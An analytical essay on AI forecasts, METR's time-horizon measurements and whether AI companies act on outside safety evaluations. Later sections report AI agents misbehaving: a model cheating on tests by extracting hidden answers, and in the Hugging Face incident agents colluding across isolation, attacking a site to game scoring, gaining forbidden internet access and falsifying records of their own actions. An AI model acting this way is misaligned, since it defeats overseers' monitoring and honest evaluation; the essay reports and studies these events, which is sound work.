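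The 65% figure is the speed of progress relative to the forecast, not the share of predictions that came true. At this pace, a milestone forecast for month 12 would arrive after about 18.5 months (12 ÷ 0.65), and one forecast for month 24 after about 37. Events that the scenario placed in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would slip to about May 2029 if the pace stayed constant. The authors did not expect it to, because they think AI will increasingly speed up its own development.

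Outsiders had noticed the lag much earlier. In August 2025, tdo (2025) posted METR's figures for GPT-5 in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform*. One reader replied that the scenario required a score of 85% by the end of that month on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, when the best model had about 75%. Another pointed out that GPT-5 could do 25-minute tasks with 80% reliability, while the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of the year. He couldn't see any model closing that gap in 2025.

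He was right about 2025. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours on the same measure in early 2026, so the curve was out by only a few months on this point. (METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, which makes the comparison rough.)

The larger difficulty is that the forecasters graded their own forecasts. They decided which sentences counted as predictions, what ambiguous sentences meant and how to combine the results. For instance, the scenario described the agents of mid-2025 as impressive but unreliable in practice, and a grader could decide that almost any product of that year fit that description. The 65% figure was unflattering, so there is little reason to suspect the forecasters of cheating, but it would be more credible if someone else had done the grading using rules written in April 2025.

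### titotal's critique of the model

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He mainly criticised the assumption that AI's time horizon might grow faster than exponentially.

Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. In the version he criticised, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.4 and the third 4.86, and the infinite series adds up to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months. The model therefore predicts that AI will handle tasks of unlimited length after five years, whatever length it can handle at the start.

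titotal argued that the authors had given little evidence for this shape, and that the curve fitted past data badly once he put in their own numbers. He also found that a graph they had circulated did not show the curve their model actually used.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted several of the criticisms and revised the model, but he still thought faster-than-exponential growth plausible. He argued that someone who can run a one-year project probably needs few new skills to run a two-year one, so the later doublings should come more easily.

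On the data available in 2025, titotal had the better case. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an exponential fitted the record up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve did, and that a hyperbolic curve also reaches infinity on a fixed date. Since then the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to less than four. If Lifland is right, the doubling time should fall like this, but a single lasting jump to a faster rate would look much the same over so short a period.

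titotal could only find these faults because the authors had published their code and assumptions. They deserve some credit for that, though a reader who saw only the scenario would not have known how much depended on one contested curve.

### Forecasts that moved in both directions

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI is 2028 |
| Late 2025 | Kokotajlo's median is around 2030, and a new model puts the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one did |
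| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the new forecast expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The milestones differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The new forecast comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which counts a superhuman AI researcher as having arrived when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team without any AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

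It is reasonable to change a forecast, and these forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. If they had only moved them earlier, readers could predict the next revision and should discount the current forecast. But Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher was about 2030 before November and is now 2027. A government should treat a date that can move three years so quickly as a warning that such a system might arrive soon, and should be reluctant to base a timetable on it.

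#### How much rests on one METR report

The forecasters name METR's November report on Anthropic as the biggest single reason for the change. They calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-times speed-up (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8), based on METR's figures of a doubled pace and an 80% share of that speed-up for AI. That puts AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

The result depends on the inputs. With a total speed-up of 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives AI a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the assumed difficulty of the test questions, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report also says that METR introduced the 80% figure with the words "We guess".

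Other evidence points to less acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR rejected training compute as the cause, but its evidence was redacted, so the economists can't check it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a week after the new forecast, OpenAI released richer data about itself and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. Anthropic may have accelerated more than OpenAI, but one company's figures aren't enough for a forecast of the whole industry.

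The February grade (65% of the scenario's pace) combined many measures of progress in 2025, while the November comparison (five months ahead of the scenario) concerns only how much AI speeds up AI research. The two results therefore don't show that the world went from behind the scenario to ahead of it.

Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration in benchmark trends a chance of about 4%. Events with a 4% chance do happen, but a surprise that large is a reason to trust the model less, and it makes the confidence of the new forecast a little odd. The forecasters say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that these would change the main conclusion. Mowshowitz, who shares most of their worries, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting.

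### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the time horizon in March 2025. METR had noticed that AI agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing any single step, and that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed.

The calculation has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates instead.
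2. An AI agent attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
3. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b), where P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon (the value of t at which P is one half) and b is the steepness of the curve. METR originally estimated h for GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. Its estimate at 80% reliability was 25 minutes, which corresponds to a b of about 0.8.

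A two-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. People often misread it as how long the AI can work alone, but the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. The human testers are also new to the task, so METR compares two-hour tasks with what a new employee could do in two hours, and somebody who knows the project might need far less. The success rate is an average, and the AI's chances vary between tasks of the same length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

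Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a test requiring only 50% success does not address reliability, which has been the main weakness of generative AI. He is right about the headline figure, but METR also publishes an 80% version and finds that both grow at similar rates. It argues that measuring 99% would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. That is a fair reason not to measure it, but an employer who needs 99% reliability still can't learn much from the chart.

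### Corrections, noise and cheating

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a penalty used in curve fitting to stop the curve from following noise. The correction lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

The error in AI's best-known chart was embarrassing, but it was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already declared. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

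The measurements also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, GPT-5's time horizon rose to more than three hours. METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer available, and found that most new values lay within the old confidence intervals.

The method works badly at the top of the range. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes to place the model on the curve, and the best models fail few of its tasks. Since May 2026, METR's chart has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

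In June, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating attempts.

Overall, METR does well at making its work checkable. It publishes its analysis code and raw data and lists its corrections, so critics can redo the statistics. But it keeps many of its test tasks private, because a model that had seen them in training would get a misleadingly high score. Outsiders therefore can't fully check whether the tasks are fair.

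### Longer tasks and real work

METR responded to the ceiling on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

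The models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when models had been clearly below it a year earlier. Both findings can be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being useful.

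Research depends a good deal on such judgement, for instance in choosing a new direction. The week-long horizon is therefore weaker evidence about automated AI research than it seems. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

#### The gap between tests and office work

Company data suggest that AI agents can handle only much shorter tasks in ordinary research than in METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In METR's tests, agents have roughly even odds of success on tasks that take a person a working week.

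Naam prefers to compare results at an 80% success rate. He finds that AI can do real tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and, after he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible requests, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* curve overstates the length of real tasks AI can do by more than a hundredfold.

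METR and *AI 2027* had both expected a gap. An expert who knows a project can be up to ten times faster than METR's testers, so a task that METR counts as ten hours might take a company's own researcher one hour. METR's tasks are also tidier than real work and have clear measures of success. And employees may give their agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

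Even a large gap between AI's performance on tests and in real work would only delay the forecasts if it stayed constant. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would delay them by about 18 months. But if AI improves more slowly at real work than on tests, the gap keeps widening and the forecasts fail. Naam thinks this is already happening, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than projected. His evidence covers a few months at one company, so it isn't conclusive, but he has identified the measurement that matters most. METR and the AI Futures Project would be more convincing if they said in advance how large a gap would change their minds.

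### The developer trial

METR's best-known result against the idea of rapid progress came from a randomised trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they already knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Because the same people worked both with and without AI, differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

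The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The trial showed that this group of programmers worked more slowly on familiar code when they used AI tools from early 2025. It did not show that AI slows programmers in general, and its results soon went out of date. The AI Prophecy Index, a website that uses AI to help score predictions, still cites the trial against a forecast that AI will raise researchers' productivity by 50–200% before AGI arrives, though results from early 2025 tools can hardly settle whether that will happen.

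METR tried to repeat the study with newer tools and published preliminary results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. The sample had also become biased, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they least wanted to do by hand. METR therefore probably missed many cases in which AI helps most. People who run several agents at once also find it hard to say how long each task took. METR thought developers were probably getting more help from AI than in early 2025 but could not tell how much.

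In July 2026 METR introduced another measure, the "expenditure horizon". This is the budget at which a human and an AI produce the same improvement; below it, the AI produces more. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, by METR's very uncertain estimate. Six models each had a budget of up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 achieved a gain of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

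### Does this make METR impartial?

Publishing the trial is some evidence that METR is impartial, since a biased organisation would have been less likely to do so. But a finding that AI slowed people down could also suit METR. If skilled people misjudge how much AI helps them, the world needs careful measurement, which METR provides.

Some people at METR have close ties to the companies it assesses. During work on the November report about Anthropic, the company offered one co-author a job, which they declined. METR disclosed the offer, and Mother Jones reports that METR's updated policy would require that person to withdraw. No METR employee held Anthropic shares at the time. Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the centre where METR began and now sits on OpenAI's board.

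How much it matters who produced a result depends on the method. METR had little room to influence the developer trial because it used random assignment and measured time, so who ran it matters little. Who produced the 80% figure matters far more, because that figure is a guess based partly on redacted evidence. METR's record of publishing awkward results makes such a guess only slightly more credible.

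### From forecasts to a plan

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, as Axios' *First look* describes it, the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly instead of racing in secret, and the companies would disclose "everything but the model weights", in Kokotajlo's words. Anyone who had the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it. In August the AI Futures Project followed with tentative proposals for American regulation.

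One objection to the project's forecasts is that a campaigner can't be a reliable forecaster. The project's plan needs short timelines, since a reader who expects superintelligence in 2045 has no use for a proposal that delays it until 2040. Concluding that progress was slowing would therefore weaken the project's own case. This could distort its forecasts without any dishonesty, because timelines depend on dozens of judgements, and people who want a pause may examine the reassuring ones more closely. The November forecast appeared with a statement that it was "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development.

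The project's defenders can reply that open advocacy is more honest than hidden values, much as Pielke argued about scientific advisers. The AI Futures Project has labelled its preference more clearly than Independent SAGE did. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls the plan "a wish list" rather than another prediction, and Rodriguez and Cox (2026) make the same distinction in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that would probably not listen. The forecast may also have led to the advocacy, rather than the reverse, because somebody who honestly expects a catastrophe in two years ought to propose a way to prevent it.

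This reply is convincing about honesty but less so about bias, because a declared preference can still affect the numbers. The forecasts give mixed evidence. The forecasters lengthened their timelines in late 2025, even though this made their warnings less urgent and invited ridicule. They shortened them after publishing a plan, but METR had also published new data by then, and people with no plan to promote moved the same way. On balance, advocacy doesn't seem to have driven the forecasts so far, but it makes outside grading more necessary. The project could invite a known sceptic such as Naam to do the next grading.

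Openly recommending a policy may reduce public trust in the authors less than their critics assume. *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, a 2017 experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues, showed 1,235 Americans different posts by a fictional climate scientist. Only a call for more nuclear power stations significantly reduced his credibility; calls for action on climate change and for limits on emissions from coal power did not. Readers seem to have minded the particular policy more than a scientist recommending one. A plan to slow AI might therefore do little harm to the authors' credibility among people who already like the idea, and more among those who don't, such as the accelerationists whose criticism Semafor reports.

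### Do people trust former insiders?

Surveys comparing public trust in universities and companies are of limited help here. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found that about half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, slightly more than said the same of technology companies. They did not ask about former company staff, or about who should warn the public.

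Former insiders might be persuasive because they seem to argue against their own interest. In a 1966 psychology experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that even a convicted criminal could be persuasive when he argued for stronger powers for prosecutors. Kokotajlo's willingness to give up his OpenAI shares might impress people in the same way. The effect should be weaker for somebody who now earns a living or a reputation from criticising a former employer.

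There is some evidence that people who don't share METR's fears trust its work. Naam argues that its chart is badly misleading about real work, yet he calls its staff competent and honest and starts from its measurements. Marcus mocks the panic over the chart but mostly objects to what readers infer from it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises claims about AI, welcomed the open-ended tasks in the November update. None of them cites Barnes's years at OpenAI. They engage with METR because it publishes numbers they can argue about, which suggests that expert readers care more about the quality of the work than about the founder's old job.

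Ministers and voters may judge credibility differently, since few of them read confidence intervals. An experiment could test this by showing people the same warning attributed to a former OpenAI researcher, a professor or a company, and then telling some of them that the forecast had turned out wrong.

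## Do AI companies act on their findings?

A company can respect METR's measurements and still ignore them when it decides what to build or release. The evidence that a company acted on a finding is usually either the company's own account or the fact that it made a change after receiving the finding. Nearly all the cases involve METR, because it has worked with the companies the longest and has published much of what it told them.

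### Who invented frontier safety policies?

METR's most widely copied idea is the frontier safety policy. In 2023, when the team was still called ARC Evals, it developed what it called a responsible scaling policy (RSP). A company would state in advance how capable a model it could handle with its current safeguards, and when it would have to stop until the safeguards improved. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the team hoped that adopting one would be "a strong and reliable signal" that a developer would notice danger and react to it.

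Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its announcement credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired the policy, although ARC Evals did not describe the idea publicly until a week later. In the forum entry *Responsible Scaling Policies*, elifland (2023) also writes that ARC Evals proposed the policies and Anthropic implemented a version. Anthropic clearly took up an outside idea, since it adopted a new rule and named the organisation the rule came from.

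Later adoptions are harder to trace to METR. It advised developers on their policies, but by 2024 governments and competitors were also pushing developers to adopt them. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and credits its own example. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies, and four more later made the same promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 that have done so. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

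Many of the policies are also weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed all 12 and found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score 54%.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 it published version 3.0, which dropped the pledge. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that the most demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will adopt them only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It kept the protections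 it already had.

Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either, which makes it hard to persuade anyone else to act.
- **Politics.** Government action on AI safety had been slow, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
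- **Safeguards it could not build alone.** It cites a RAND report which calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

An executive told TIME, in remarks relayed by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund are milder, partly because the pledge always had an escape clause. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second, in October 2024, extended this to any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that it's better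 to admit the constraint than to keep a promise the company wouldn't honour. Their argument is a fair defence of the 2026 decision, but it makes the original pledge look worse, because the escape clause was in a footnote and Anthropic did little to correct people who thought the pledge was binding.

#### What was the policy worth?

The policy did change what Anthropic built. The company says that, to comply, it developed better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated that level of protection in May 2025, and the filters stayed in place after it rewrote the policy. Anthropic is describing its own motives, but the account is plausible because the policy required these safeguards for that kind of risk.

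Anthropic says the safeguards it built under the policy also placed only a reasonable burden on it. A pause could have made it fall behind its competitors, and Anthropic removed the obligation to pause before ever having to honour it. So the policy's value lay roughly in those safeguards, plus some embarrassment for Anthropic when it publicly retreated. The policy was a poor guide to what the company would do when an important release was at stake, which was what METR had most wanted to know.

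OpenAI had already made a similar change. According to Fortune (2025), it said in April 2025 that it would consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had released a similar one. Previously it had ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five large developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these still had "weak teeth". They sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

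Outside evaluators could have helped with one of these weaknesses. Anthropic itself judged whether a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare a crossing, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. METR would have had the same ambiguous test results, but without Anthropic's interest in reading them favourably.

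### The gpt-oss review

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b provides the best evidence that companies act on outside advice, because both OpenAI and outside reviewers counted the recommendations. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and train it further, and OpenAI can't take it back. Before releasing it in August 2025, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could train it to reach the "High" level of danger in the company's safety framework. It asked METR and other outsiders to review its methods for testing biological, chemical and cyber risks.

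METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and classed six of them as highly urgent.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count | Highly urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better ways to bring out the model's full ability | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | None made |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 5 of 6 |

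OpenAI says that it incorporated nine. The difference may be the sixth urgent recommendation, which METR counts as only partially addressed.

The evidence that METR's advice contributed to OpenAI's changes is unusually good. OpenAI's documentation for the model has an appendix listing which recommendations it adopted and which it did not. Some of the changes were also quite specific. OpenAI reran all its models on a biology test after correcting a version that had exaggerated their performance, and it added training data that more closely resembled the test. It also published its assumptions about how much money and expertise an attacker would have. But other reviewers were advising OpenAI at the same time, so METR may share the credit for some of these changes.

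The recommendation that OpenAI only partially addressed would have constrained it most. METR wanted clear criteria for deciding when a model counts as "High". OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk but didn't share them. Without the thresholds, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the next model has crossed one, or whether OpenAI changed them after seeing the results.

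OpenAI also had to approve METR's account of the review. METR made one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a reference to differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version, which had come up in the discussion of those criteria.

OpenAI accepted about half of METR's recommendations, but it had already limited what METR could recommend. Each proposal had to concern catastrophic risk, improve the testing, and be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. The review therefore shows that OpenAI will improve an experiment on outside advice, but provides very little evidence about whether it would cancel a release.

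### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report as practice for possible future obligations, together with an internal review and one by METR, its first of Anthropic.

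Four months later, version 3.0 of the RSP required outside review, which appears to build on the pilot. But the requirement applies only if a model could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields, and if Anthropic considers its report "significantly redacted". Anthropic said its models at the time did not require a review, so METR's later reviews were also voluntary.

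In two cases, the documents changed while METR was reviewing them. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version it received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in the revised version generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places.

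The same thing happened with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR reviewed the section on automated research as it stood on 27 April, then wrote a second review that took into account changes it expected Anthropic to make.

METR's comments probably prompted some of these revisions, since Anthropic had invited them and revised the text soon afterwards. But Anthropic's own staff also review drafts, and the timing alone can't show who prompted which change. The revisions were also to a description of the risk, and a company can describe a risk more accurately without making its models or safeguards safer. A more accurate report does, however, give everybody else a better chance of noticing a problem.

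After the revisions, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but it still made the important criticism that the argument overlooked acceleration short of full automation. Anthropic may have taken some of this advice, but evidently not enough, since METR faulted its August report on the same subject six months later.

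### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's response to the attack of July 2026 was much more expensive than anything it had done on outside advice. The dates and the scope of the investigation make it doubtful that METR, whose report appeared during the same weeks, prompted that response.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concentrated on 7 to 13 July. METR's two researchers and Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked mainly from a large collection of the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They reached three main findings:

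1. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
2. Many of the agents had unintentionally received impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test scored them, and they were less interested in stealing the answers.
3. Agents researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that the team evaluated contained some falsification, all of it on a small scale.

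These findings changed what the public knew. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the attack was much larger than previously believed. The findings drew attention, but OpenAI acted on them only if it did something differently as a result.

#### What came first

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
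| 19–21 July | Detects the activity, begins stopping the test and discloses its part in the attack | Not yet on site |
| Just after the incident | Pauses research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Not yet on site |
| 29–31 July | | First visit |
| 5–6 August | | Second visit, after a first report to OpenAI |
| 7 August | Decides that its unreleased Astra model may have critical cyber abilities, and then extends monitoring to all use of Astra with tools | |
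| 15–16 August | | Third visit, after a second report to OpenAI |
| 18 August | Announces a two-week pause in some training, stronger isolation, wider monitoring and a revision of its safety framework | |
| 26 August | Publishes its own report and describes new training and incident procedures | Publish their report |

METR can't have caused the emergency measures of July, but it could have privately influenced the changes announced on 18 August. Although those changes came eight days before METR's public report, OpenAI had by then received two reports from the investigators, who had spent six days on its premises.

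There is no good evidence that METR's investigation led OpenAI to change its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the changes to the Hugging Face attack and to the company's own evidence about Astra. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the incident had underscored the urgency. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions METR's investigation but does not credit it with any particular change. METR says its work partly informed OpenAI's report, which METR did not see before publication.

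METR also had no mandate to propose fixes, and its investigation did not cover OpenAI's plans for fixing the problem or how OpenAI ran its own inquiry. In late August OpenAI said it was training agents to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Both measures fit METR's findings, but OpenAI had reached similar conclusions from its own data. It calculated, for instance, that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

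#### An accident moved OpenAI further than advice had

OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards. No company is known to have committed comparable computing power or accepted a comparable delay because of a METR recommendation.

METR warned in its Frontier Risk Report in May that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments. OpenAI took part in that report, yet in July its monitors were not running on the tests that led to the attack. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on escalation. A company that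 loses track of warnings from its own employees will probably also lose track of warnings from outsiders, unless someone with authority has to answer them.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, METR set out what a thorough investigation would need. This included the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI supplied a good part of this. It answered questions, provided more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and widened the dataset after METR pointed out gaps. Widening the dataset is a small but well-documented case of a company acting on METR's feedback. But OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training, so METR could not investigate where the behaviour came from.

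Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. In October, METR proposed that companies treat the tools that record agents' actions as security-critical infrastructure. It should be easier to check whether companies follow this than most of METR's advice, because it names a specific practice to change.

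OpenAI is also rewriting its safety framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August. The company said it intended to involve external organisations as its approach develops. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July. External organisations may therefore have more to contribute than before, but there may also be fewer OpenAI staff whose job is to listen to them.

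### Has an outside finding stopped a release?

None of the METR reviews described here is known to have delayed or stopped a release. This is weaker evidence that companies ignore METR's findings than it seems, because its published reviews of new models have often been reassuring. For example, METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk incremental improvement on earlier models for the threats it examined, which gave OpenAI no reason to hold the model back. We would learn much more from a case in which METR told a company shortly before a launch that the risk was unacceptable.

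Outsiders may already have stopped a release without the public knowing. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on that model, and a company that postponed a launch after a bad result might prefer not to explain why. Anyone claiming publicly that this had happened would need a dated warning, a planned launch date and some sign that the warning influenced the people who changed the date.

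The best-known cancelled release doesn't meet this standard. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a release for safety reasons. METR's report on the July attack may have made OpenAI more cautious, but the reported reason was the company's own test results. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

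It matters who decides to stop, because a company that relies on its own tests also chooses which tests to run and how bad a result must be before it stops. We can infer little from OpenAI's restraint in September about what it would do if its own tests were reassuring and METR's were not.

### A standards authority run by the companies

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to set up their own safety standards body, without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, apparently under the name Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

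There is a good case for such a body. Anthropic and OpenAI have both cited the lack of standards to explain the limits of their arrangements for embedded evaluators. A shared standard could specify how much time, access and freedom to publish an evaluator must have, and METR could then hold a company to it. It could also ease the fear of falling behind, which Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pledge to pause, if a company's main competitors accepted the same rule at the same time. The three founders would still have to worry about Meta, xAI and Chinese developers.

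A body controlled by industry can still work. German boiler owners successfully ran their own inspection association, but it sent inspectors to look at boilers. A body that only writes standards would leave the AI companies to decide who checks them and what happens when they fail.

The gpt-oss review suggests how this could go wrong. OpenAI set the scope, METR worked within it, and the review did not address whether to release the model. If the new authority accepted such reviews as sufficient, its members could show governments a certificate and would have less reason to give METR anything more. Evaluators would have a recognised role, but a smaller one than METR now has at Anthropic.

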